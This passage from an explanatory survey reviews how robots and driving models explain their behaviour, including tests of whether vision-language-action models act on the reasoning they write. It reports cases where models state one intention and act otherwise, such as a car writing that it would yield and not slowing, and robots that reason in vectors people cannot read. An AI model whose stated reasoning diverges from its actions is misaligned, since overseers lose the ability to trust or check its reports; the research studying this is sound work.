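Stein also trained the network this way, adjusting it on each example towards the choice of an oracle, a program that knows the whole map. Over 1,000 trips in simulated university buildings, the robot's average distance was 9.1% shorter than that of a simple planner that treats all unseen space as empty. Without the explanation step in training, the reduction was 5.1%. Stein then reran the 50 trips on which the robot had done worst compared with the simple planner, using one explanation to correct the network during each. The average distance on these trips fell from 124 to 94,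 still longer than the simple planner's 85. Stein reports a total reduction of 12.7% after these corrections, but that figure adds percentages with different bases. The published averages imply about 12.3%.

The changes behind the explanations contain enough information to improve the robot's routes. Whether people can use the sentences is unknown, because the oracle stood in for the human and the robot kept the whole altered network, including the changes it hadn't reported.

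The names of the estimates may also mislead. Stein warns that training for short routes can push the network towards artificially high probabilities, so that the robot doesn't miss a way through. Doorways rated "90% likely" might then lead to the goal less often than that, even though the number helps the planner work well. Researchers can check this by counting how often such doorways lead to the goal. But this method of explanation can't tell people why the classroom's estimate was so high, because it doesn't show what in the image led to it.

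### A utility function learned from demonstrations

A robot can also learn the weights in its utility function. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot arm that learns from people how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The arm scores a movement τ as Σ θᵢφᵢ(τ), the same form as a cost function with named quantities. Each φᵢ is a feature, such as the cup's tilt or its distance from a laptop, and the robot estimates each weight θᵢ from demonstrations.

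Demonstrations don't always contain enough information for this. Suppose a person always keeps the cup upright but passes the laptop at anything from 20 to 80 centimetres. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. Merker and colleagues express this by giving each feature an attention level βᵢ and assuming that people produce movements with probability

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

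If βᵢ is zero, the term for that feature disappears, and every value of the weight θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well. More demonstrations given without attention to that feature would not determine it.

The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. It compares each feature's variance with the variance produced by simulated demonstrators who did or didn't care about that feature, and works out which set of features the person most probably neglected. It then uses a template to produce a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When learning, it assumes that the person paid high attention to the laptop and low attention to everything else in the new demonstrations, and the reverse in the original ones.

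Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm, which they guided by hand. Each gave demonstrations with no guidance, after watching the robot's current best attempt, and after an explanation. Merker and colleagues measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned function, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best available movements.

| Before demonstrating | Change in reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
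|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Watched the robot's attempt | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Heard the explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only the explanation led to an improvement, though a small one, and the differences in workload and preference were not significant. Most of the gain came from the robot taking account of what it had asked for when it learned from the demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues ignored the attention levels and treated all demonstrations alike, the change after explanations was −0.017, no better than in the other conditions. When they assumed attention to the right feature in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. The explanation did affect people, who mostly reported concentrating on the feature it named. After watching the robot's attempt, they often picked the wrong feature. The explanation always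 named the right feature, so the study doesn't show what happens when the robot names the wrong one.

The sentence about the laptop describes a gap in the robot's knowledge of its own utility function. A robot with a hand-specified function has no such gap. Once the robot has learned the weights, it can compare two movements term by term, as a planner does with weights set by an engineer. But it can't learn or mention a preference that no feature measures. If the owner dislikes the noise of fast movements and the features measure only distances and tilt, the robot will never say it is uncertain about noise.

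### Named concepts inside a driving network

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, added named concepts to a network that had already learned to drive. The original network scored possible paths by how closely they resembled human driving. Kenny and colleagues replaced its last layer with two new ones. The first estimates how well concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist" apply to each path. The second calculates the path's score from these estimates alone. In simulation, the car's driving performance changed by less than 1%.

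The numbers on the car's display determined its choice of path, because the final score depends on nothing else, but the names given to those numbers are less dependable. On new data, precision (the share of the concepts the network assigned that matched the labels) averaged 23%.

In one road test, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The safety driver thought the cone was the reason, but the display showed a peak for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle ahead. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, which ruled out the driver's explanation. Fully confirming the display's explanation would have required lowering the value of the "approaching stopped vehicle" concept while leaving everything else unchanged. Still, the car's behaviour was consistent with the display, and the mistaken report of a vehicle is an example of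 a faithful explanation from a system that is wrong about the world.

In another test, the car always stopped for a cyclist, yet the cyclist concept stayed below 1%. The concept readings covered only the learned planner, which had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit them. A separate set of handwritten safety rules had stopped the car each time. The driver had noticed the low reading and become more cautious, which turned out to be justified.

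Kenny and colleagues then showed reconstructions of the tests to 120 people online. Those who saw the concepts agreed less with the driver's mistaken first impressions than those who saw a generic explanation (average ratings of 3.37 and 5.46). The design of the comparison explains part of this difference, since only the first group saw evidence that pointed to another cause.

### Describing a policy from outside

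Even when a network has no named quantities, a program can record what the robot does and describe the pattern. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) sample a robot's behaviour in many situations and fit short logical conditions to it, so that the robot can answer questions about when it takes an action. They apply this method to several kinds of controller, from handwritten conditional code to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error.

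Such conditions can fit perfectly and still give the wrong reason. Suppose a learned letter robot has made 50 trips:

| Trips | Boxes in corridor B | Lights in corridor B | Corridor taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in the evening | Yes | Off | A |
| 20 during the day | No | On | B |

"I take corridor A when there are boxes in B" and "I take corridor A when B is dark" are both true of every trip. If the program can describe boxes but not lighting, it can find only the first explanation, even though the network may be responding to the darkness and ignoring the boxes. The explanation would correctly summarise the 50 trips and probably predict the next 50. But an owner who cleared the boxes one evening, when B was still dark, would be surprised to see the robot take corridor A anyway.

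*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach with newer tools. It fits a decision tree to recorded behaviour, extracts a description from the tree, and uses a language model to put the description into words. The method works for any policy because it needs only the recorded situations and actions, and it assumes the robot's reward function is unknown. So if the explanation includes that the robot wanted to avoid a collision, that purpose comes from the language model's general knowledge of why people avoid boxes.

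Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, do include purposes in their explanations. Their main example is an agent that learned to play a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Engineers first draw a graph of what affects what in the game. For example, the number of supply depots and barracks affects the size of the army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings it destroys. Each arrow in the graph is linked to an action. While the agent trains, a program fits an equation to each arrow.

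To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the chain of arrows from the action to the reward and reports its beginning and end. For "why not build barracks?", it compares two chains. In the published example, the agent has one supply depot but should have three according to the equations, so it answers that building a depot is more desirable because its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

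A planner would have used a causal chain like this one to choose the action. Madumal and colleagues' agent is model-free, meaning it learned which actions tend to be rewarded without learning a model of their effects. The graph describes the game, and the explanation assumes that the agent acts as someone who understood the game would. The agent may have built the depot only because building depots in similar situations had usually led to a higher reward.

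The equations predicted the StarCraft agent's next action up to 95% of the time, but were only about 57% accurate for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous movements the method doesn't handle well. In a study with 120 people, some watched clips of the StarCraft agent and asked questions about its actions, while others watched without explanations. Everyone then predicted what the agent would do next in eight new clips. Those who received the causal explanations scored 10.90 out of 16 on average, compared with 8.53 for those without explanations. A person who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. If only correct predictions count, the figures correspond to about 68% and 53%. Explanations made no significant difference to trust.

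This is a good result for a learned policy, because predicting a new action is harder than finding a reason in a text. It means an explanation can help people predict what a policy will do even if it doesn't describe how the policy works. But participants did slightly worse when the agent did something unlike what they had seen in training.

### Sentences learned from examples

A program can also learn the explanations themselves. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, wanted people without technical training to be able to help a stuck robot. Their simulated robot follows a sequence of named steps to move an object, such as a milk carton, from a table to a counter, and fails for one of six reasons. In a first study with 70 people, human-written explanations helped most when they gave both the last step the robot had completed and the reason for the failure.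 One such explanation is that the robot had finished scanning but couldn't find the object because it was hidden from view.

Das and colleagues then trained a network to write such sentences. Its input includes the names of nearby objects, several distances, the robot's speed and the status of each step. People had annotated 60 simulated runs in a kitchen, and the network learned to reproduce their wording. In a simulated office that was not in its training data, 81.81% of its sentences exactly matched the correct ones.

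The remaining sentences were just as fluent. Some described an object as too far away when the real problem was that it was too close to other objects or that the robot's controller had failed. A user who believed this would move the object nearer, even though its distance was fine. The network had learned only which sentence usually goes with which readings, so it could not tell apart two causes that produce similar readings.

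In a second study of 41 people, those given the network's explanations did about as well as those given handwritten ones, and identified more failures than those given none. But the groups had only 12 to 15 members, so the study could easily have missed a difference. Das and colleagues had also trained ten versions of the network and used the one that did best on the office simulations, the same ones participants saw.

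Vision-language models can now describe robot failures without a fixed set of sentences. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) criticises earlier fine-tuned models for choosing from a list of known failure types, and trains its own model to explain failures in open-ended text. Such models still have trouble telling whether a robot failed at all. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 systems on 2,197 attempts by real and simulated robots. The best system had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. When the evidence was unclear, the systems tended to report success. More reasoning didn't fix this, and wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning than right ones. Most systems trained specifically on robot failures did worse than general-purpose models.

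Even a plain report of what happened is hard to produce from images. DeChant and Bauer (2022), in *Summarizing a virtual robot's past actions in natural language*, generated one-sentence summaries of household tasks in a simulator and checked 50 of each kind by hand. One method generated the sentence directly from video frames. Another first translated the frames into planning language, the kind of notation a planner uses to list its steps, and then turned that into a sentence.

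| Starting point | What wrote the summary | Summaries without errors |
|---|---|---|
| True plan | Pretrained language model (T5) | 98% |
| Frames, translated into planning language | Pretrained language model (T5) | 54% |
| True plan and frames | Network trained from scratch | 56% |
| Frames only | Network trained from scratch | 38% |

DeChant and Bauer conclude that using planning language as an intermediate step is promising. It raised the number of correct summaries from 19 to 27 out of 50 (38% to 54%), which could still be chance. The method with this step also used a better model, T5, to write the summaries. Given the true plan, T5 got 98% right and the network trained from scratch only 56%, so T5 may account for much of the improvement. In rooms that were new to the system, both methods scored practically the same on one standard measure of overlap with human summaries (0.518 and 0.519),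 and the method with the intermediate step scored slightly better on another.

The gap between the true plan and the one the program reconstructed from images is much larger. A robot with a planner stores the true plan, though outside a simulator like this one its actions may not always go as planned.

### Finding out what caused the behaviour

An explanation fitted to recorded behaviour can confuse factors that occurred together in the recordings. More recordings of the same kind won't reveal the mistake about the boxes in corridor B. Someone has to test the two factors separately, by putting boxes there with the lights on and by switching the lights off with no boxes there. If the robot takes B in the first case and A in the second, it is responding to the light.

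Newer work is more explicit about this limit. *CausalXRL* (2026) learns causal graphs for trained agents from recorded episodes. It describes the graphs as "surrogates" that should match the agents' behaviour, and does not claim that they recover the agents' internal reasoning. Its evaluation therefore measures how well the graphs predict what the agents do.

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add random disturbances to a policy's actions as it runs, measure the effect on the total reward, and fit a simpler causal model that has to respond to such disturbances in nearly the same way. They used this method to find biases and typical failures in policies, including one for robot table tennis. It shows which changes in movement lead to success or failure, but doesn't explain why the policy chose the movement.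 For example, pushing the letter robot into corridor A or B at random would show that it has more collisions in B, but not that the risk of a collision is what normally makes it choose A.

To learn that, researchers have to change the policy's inputs or its internal activations. Changing the scene, as with the boxes and lights, shows what the robot responds to. Changing the activations, as Grant and colleagues did by copying them from one task into another, can show what the network uses to produce the movement. This is easier when a system has a separate number for each concept, as Kenny and colleagues' car does, because researchers know which number to change.

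A more practical way to test an explanation of a failure is to carry out the repair it implies. If the robot couldn't grasp the milk because it was too far away, moving the milk closer should solve the problem, and clearing the objects around it should not.

The same applies when the model that controls a robot explains its own failures afterwards. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) collected such explanations from leading general-purpose models that had tried to operate a simulated arm, and treated them as hypotheses because they may not give the real cause. The arm often did not move as the model had commanded. A log of commanded and actual positions can confirm the mismatch, but only another attempt with the movement corrected can show whether it caused the failure.

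## Robots that write out their reasoning before they act

Some robots write out their reasoning before they move, so the text could help produce the movement, unlike an explanation written after a failed movement or one fitted from outside. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether the text does influence the movement, and the results differed between robots.

These robots run vision-language-action models. Engineers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from internet data to produce text about images, and train it further on robot demonstrations until it outputs movements. OpenVLA, an open-source example, outputs movements as tokens, the units of text a language model works with. It splits the range of each dimension of a movement into 256 bins, treats each bin as a token, and outputs seven tokens at each step. OpenVLA goes straight from images to movements, while a reasoning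 model first writes a reasoning trace, which becomes part of its input when it chooses the movement.

### Where the words come from

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, where they trained OpenVLA to write a trace at each step. The trace restates the instruction, lists a plan, names the current subtask and gives a simple movement such as "move left". It ends with the gripper's position in the image and a box around each object. For the letter errand, it might begin: "Deliver the letter. Plan: enter the mail room, pick up the letter, take corridor A, hand over the letter. Now: take corridor A."

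The people who demonstrated the tasks had not recorded any reasoning. Zawalski and colleagues therefore generated it afterwards:

1. A vision-language model described the scene, and an object detector located the objects.
2. A program checked how the robot moved over the next four time steps and chose one of 729 movement phrases.
3. Other software located the gripper in the image.
4. Gemini 1.0, a Google language model, received the instruction, the scene description and the movements. It wrote a plan, the subtask for each step, and a short reason for each subtask and movement.

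The reasons in the training data are post-hoc explanations, since Gemini already had the robot's route when it wrote them. Suppose a demonstrator took corridor A out of habit while there were boxes in corridor B. Gemini would probably give the boxes as the reason, and a model trained on this text would learn to do the same. The model's explanation would not show whether its own movements depend on the boxes.

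The traces raised OpenVLA's success rate by 28 percentage points on tasks with new objects, scenes and instructions, without any additional robot demonstrations. People could also correct the robot's behaviour by changing its reasoning. The main drawback was speed, because the model had to produce 350 tokens per step instead of 7. Zawalski and colleagues reduced the delay by reusing parts of the trace, such as the plan, for several steps.

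But a higher success rate doesn't show that the robot acts on the reasoning it writes. For example, learning to write down where objects are may improve a model's vision even if the model ignores the text when it moves. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, meaning any reasoning that improves the robot's performance.

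### Two routes from the image to the movement

The probability that a reasoning model writes a certain trace and then takes a certain action is

p(action, trace | observation) = p(action | trace, observation) × p(trace | observation)

The last factor is the probability of the trace given what the robot observes, mainly its camera images. The factor before it is the probability of the action given both the trace and the observation. Because the observation appears in both factors, it can influence the action through the trace or directly. The formula holds regardless of how much the model uses each route.

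Suppose two letter robots see boxes in corridor B, and both write "B is blocked, so I will take A". One relies on its text and the other ignores it:

| | Relies on its text | Ignores its text |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking A after its own text | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of taking A if someone changes the text to "take B" | 5% | 95% |

To find out whether a robot's written reasoning affects its actions, researchers have to change the text and see whether the robot's behaviour changes. Comparing the text with the actions isn't enough, because the two can match even when the text has no effect.

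Foutter and colleagues describe a strict form of faithfulness that closes the direct route. Their driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and in the strict form each part depends only on the one before:

p(description | observation) × p(justification | description) × p(decision | justification) × p(action | decision)

If a car's written decision fully determined its action, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" would make the car turn right. Kenny and colleagues' car came close to this, because its network's last layer scored each path from the named concepts alone. A robot that writes sentences can hardly do the same, because "take corridor A" doesn't give the position of the door frame, and the robot still needs the image to steer through it. It is more realistic to require that the text determine which corridor the robot takes, while the image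 supplies the details.

### Why matching words are not enough

Foutter and colleagues tested whether better driving comes with better reasoning by comparing versions of Alpamayo, a driving model from Nvidia, from before and after reinforcement learning. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene.

The later version's steering improved most reliably in scenes where it wrote the better text. But it also improved in scenes where both texts were similar and neither fitted the road, and in some where the earlier version wrote the better text. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than better text. The comparison can't show how much, because it divides 200 scenes among several categories and doesn't change any of the texts.

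Foutter and colleagues then defined five checks for consistency:

- The description fits the scene.
- The justification follows from the description.
- The decision follows from the justification.
- The planned path carries out the decision.
- The planned path also fits the justification.

They prove that a strictly faithful model passes all five, assuming a perfect judge. But a model that passes all five may not be faithful, since it could choose its path directly from the image and also write text that matches. For example, the letter robot that ignores its text would pass.

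Failing a check does not always prove unfaithfulness either. The proof depends on the assumption that a part generated from the previous one also agrees with it in meaning. A car that brakes because it has misidentified a traffic cone as a vehicle, as Kenny and colleagues' car may have done, would fail the first check even if it reported its reason faithfully.

Next, they trained a model called Pinocchio to perform the checks and used its verdicts as a reward for their own driving model. Pinocchio learned from labels by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87% to 95% of examples, depending on the check. The training scenes came from the United States, and these results are for about 20,000 scenes in Germany:

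| What the training rewarded | Average path error | Traces that passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reasoning that matches an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's checks | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Pinocchio's reward raised consistency by 18 percentage points compared with training for accurate paths alone, and increased the path error by about 4%. However, Gemini also graded the final test, so the model may partly have learned to write what Gemini accepts.

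Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to help most in rare situations. They had Gemini add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to images of 66 scenes, and counted how often a model both recognised the hazard and responded to it for that reason. Their model did so in 7.6% of cases and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%. That is a difference of about five scenes against three, though they describe it as a 1.6-fold improvement. In one scene, Alpamayo wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down.

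### What happens when researchers change the words

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) directly compared whether a model's text matches its actions with whether the text causes them. It tested driving models in a simulator and classified both their text and their requested speed as accelerating, keeping speed or slowing down. ORION looked the most faithful by this measure, because its text and requested speed agreed 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation and the distance. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell to 13% as it approached a stopped car, largely because it had slowed down early and kept writing that it should.

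The researchers then replaced the models' text and kept everything else the same. As a control, they put each model's own text back in by the same procedure, which changed nothing in any of 24 experiments. These are the effects on how far ORION planned to travel in three seconds on an empty road:

| Text given to ORION | Steps with a shorter planned distance | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| A trace it had written before braking | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
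| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

The text ORION writes affects its driving, but not through what the text means. A text about accelerating even made it brake more. The text and the driving probably agree because both depend on the same images, so the text is useful for predicting what ORION will do but not for explaining why.

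Alpamayo 1.5's plans changed according to the meaning of the inserted text. Text about a pedestrian or car when the road was empty made it plan a shorter distance, and text about accelerating made it plan a longer one. When the researchers kept inserting text about a car, the vehicle that the model was driving had travelled 20 metres less than normal after six seconds. The effects were three to five times weaker in an earlier version, Alpamayo R1. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which Nvidia had used to make version 1.5's actions match its text more closely.

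This influence is also dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 in simulation with an obstacle in the road. The model always stopped when it used its own reasoning. When they instead gave it text stating that the road was clear, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. The text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. They conclude that a model that acts on its written reasoning also acts on the mistakes in it, while a model that ignores its reasoning is safer from such mistakes but can't explain itself.

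These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. Alpamayo learned from real-world recordings, so the simulator's images may have weakened its vision and given the words more influence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the measured sizes as upper limits, but expect the effects to go in the same direction on real roads.

### Correcting a car's reasoning

If a robot acts on its trace, correcting a mistaken trace should improve its behaviour. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Reasoning Helps Action* with one driving model and one robot-arm model. They distinguish correctability (whether a program can find and fix errors in the trace) from actionability (whether the fixes change behaviour in the intended direction).

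Their program, TRUST, reads the trace while the robot is writing it. From the camera images and the words so far, it estimates the probability that the finished trace will be correct, meaning that its claims fit the scene and the behaviour it proposes is appropriate. If the estimate is too low, TRUST adjusts the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × (token's score − average score of the ten))

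A token's score is the log-odds that the trace will be correct if the model picks that token, and β sets the strength of the correction. TRUST never changes the robot's own model, so any difference in behaviour comes from the words in the trace.

In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 approaches a yellow left-turn arrow while the light for traffic going straight is green. It writes a trace about accelerating because the light is green. When the researchers replace this with a trace about stopping for the arrow, the car plans to slow down. The correction reduces the average distance between the recorded path and the closest of the car's six planned paths from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

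TRUST raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by Claude Opus 5. Karnik and colleagues then ran 888 clips in a simulator, counting a clip as hard if the uncorrected car strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path. They also tried a simpler method that has the model write four complete traces and uses the one TRUST rates highest.

| | Own trace | Best of four | TRUST |
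|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, 300 hard clips | 15.33% | 15.33% | 10.67% |
| Collisions, all 888 clips | 16.22% | 16.33% | 15.32% |
| Greatest distance from recorded path, hard clips | 67.3 m | 61.7 m | 59.6 m |

On the hard clips, TRUST reduced collisions from 46 to 32, a significant difference. Across all clips, it reduced them from 144 to 136, which was not significant. Collisions on the remaining 588 clips therefore rose slightly, from 98 to 104.

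Luck probably doesn't explain TRUST's result on the hard clips. A car that does badly partly by bad luck will tend to do better on a second attempt whatever anyone changes, so choosing hard clips could favour TRUST. But the best-of-four method also gave the car another attempt, and the number of collisions on these clips stayed at 46.

The car's speed also changed in line with its written reasoning. With TRUST, Alpamayo wrote 6,066 statements about braking on the hard clips, compared with 2,701 without it. The total loss of speed after such statements rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second.

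*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that conflicts with these findings. When Alpamayo 1.5 was given traces that called for incompatible behaviours, its planned path stayed the same. The path also stayed the same whichever of the model's inputs was masked, so the image overriding the text can't easily explain the result. But the experiment covered only one scene. Alpamayo often acts on its text, as the larger studies show, but this result shows that it doesn't always do so.

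Chembu and colleagues mainly test whether driving models can identify what causes a car's behaviour. They wrote 7,285 questions about real street scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%, although answers the scoring program couldn't read counted as wrong.

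Accuracy in answering questions was almost uncorrelated with path error (−0.1), so good driving is poor evidence that a model can explain its driving. But 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and a model that answers questions about red lights incorrectly could still act on the reasoning it writes.

### Correcting a robot arm's reasoning

Karnik and colleagues got a very different result with DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. It writes a trace, outputs ten steps of movement and then writes a new trace. TRUST raised the accuracy of the trace's claims about whether the robot was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, and of its claims about what to do next from 68.8% to 85.9%. Yet the robot's success rate over 1,509 simulated tasks barely changed, from 78.86% to 78.26%.

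The corrections did have effects. They turned 68 failures into successes, but they also turned 77 successes into failures. To find out whether the meaning of the words mattered, Karnik and colleagues replaced the traces in 100 episodes:

| Trace given to DeepThinkVLA | Success | Gripper commands that differed from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86% | 0% |
| Correct | 89% | 19.1% |
| Actions reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% | 18.8% |
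| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success was significant, though a test of this size could miss an effect of up to about 10 percentage points. Reversing the actions changed about as many gripper commands as deleting the trace, and fewer than gibberish did. As with ORION, the text influences what the robot does, but the robot does not follow it as instructions.

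### When the gripper doesn't move

Karnik and colleagues also searched DeepThinkVLA's traces for intentions to grasp or release something and measured how the robot's fingers moved over the next ten steps. The fingers moved in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases and in the opposite direction in 14.9%. In the remaining 76.1%, they moved by no more than 2 millimetres.

The 9.0% makes the traces look less faithful than the evidence warrants, because a gripper can have good reasons to stay still:

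- It may already be holding the object, so the fingers can't close any further.
- The arm may still be on its way. The letter robot could write "pick up the letter" while it was approaching the shelf, and this would be a true statement of its intention.
- The trace may mention a later step, as in "move the cup to the table, then release it".

It is fairer to count only the cases where the gripper moved. In 37.5% of those, it moved in the stated direction, which is still worse than chance. Some of the opposite movements may be harmless, since a robot often has to open its fingers before it can grasp something. Closing the fingers after writing about releasing an object is harder to excuse. DeepThinkVLA did this in 23.7% of the cases where it stated an intention to release, and opened its fingers in only 8.7%.

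In some of these cases, the movement may have been right and the trace wrong. In one published example, DeepThinkVLA wrote that it was holding a coffee pot and should put it on the stove, although its gripper was empty. A robot that then grasped the pot would be acting correctly, but its trace would be wrong about both the scene and its next action.

The replacement tests are stronger evidence than the finger measurements because they don't depend on interpreting a still gripper. But their results may not apply to every task. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found that on tasks where only language specified the goal, a corrected trace recovered 47.8 percentage points of DeepThinkVLA's lost success, though success remained 38.0 points below normal. The trace may therefore matter mainly when the robot can't identify the goal any other way.

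### Choosing movements that fit the words

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a simpler mismatch, in which the robot's plan is right but its movements don't carry it out. In one example, a robot has to put soup and butter into a basket. It correctly writes that it needs to pick up the soup, then grasps the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, the model's written plans were always correct, and most failures came from the movements.

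Wu and colleagues call this a lack of faithfulness, but they mean that the robot doesn't achieve what it wrote. A robot might reach for the soup because of its plan but knock the soup over. The plan would still be a faithful explanation of what the robot was trying to do.

Their method makes the robot choose movements that match its plan:

1. The robot writes the next step of its plan.
2. It generates several possible movements for this step.
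3. A simulator predicts the outcome of each.
4. A vision-language model picks the movement whose outcome best fits the written step, and the robot carries it out.

This method improved success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of tasks. The words also help determine which movement the robot chooses. If someone changed "soup" to "butter", the vision-language model would favour a movement that picks up the butter, provided the robot had generated one. However, the method needs a good way to predict outcomes, which is easier in a simulator than in a real kitchen. The trace consists of the plan, the steps already done and the next step, so it tells a listener what the robot is about to do, but not why it chose this plan over another.

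### What users can read

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced Gemini Robotics 1.5 as a model that "thinks before taking action and shows its process". The company also advertised that thinking before acting makes the robots' decisions "more transparent in natural language". Neither claim establishes that the robots act on the reasoning they write out.

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 1.5 together with a separate reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. When one model reasons and another moves the robot, the first could explain a plan accurately but be unable to explain why the second moved an arm in a particular way. The same problem arises whenever a language model writes plans for a separate controller.

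*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the next version in July. Its summary covers whole-body control, fine dexterity and teamwork. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) followed in November. Its summary promises better dexterity, reliability and safety but doesn't mention a trace that users can read, so it is unclear whether version 2.5 still shows its reasoning as version 1.5 did.

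### Reasoning without words

Some researchers are now replacing the written reasoning with something people can't read. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, argue that language is too coarse for controlling movement. A robot may output many short stretches of movement while working on one written step, so the step gives little guidance about each one. Words also express exact positions and motion poorly.

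Their model instead produces vectors (lists of numbers), which they call "continuous thoughts", and uses them to generate the movements. It never converts them into text. During training, a second version of the model, based on a running average of the first, must also predict the right movements using these vectors. This is meant to prevent the vectors from becoming a code that only one network can use.

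On simulated tasks with changed objects, positions, instructions and goals, the model succeeded 64.0% of the time on average, compared with 58.0% for π0.5, a leading model without this step. It also raised success on subtasks by 40.4% on one real robot and by 26.3% on another. Other recent systems also reason in internal states instead of text.

Wu, Matsushima and Ota call their vectors shareable and verifiable, by which they mean that another network can use them to act, not that a person can check them. To explain such a robot, a program would first have to translate the vectors into words. Researchers would then have to test the translation by changing the vectors and watching what the robot does, much as Grant and colleagues did when they copied activations from one task into another.
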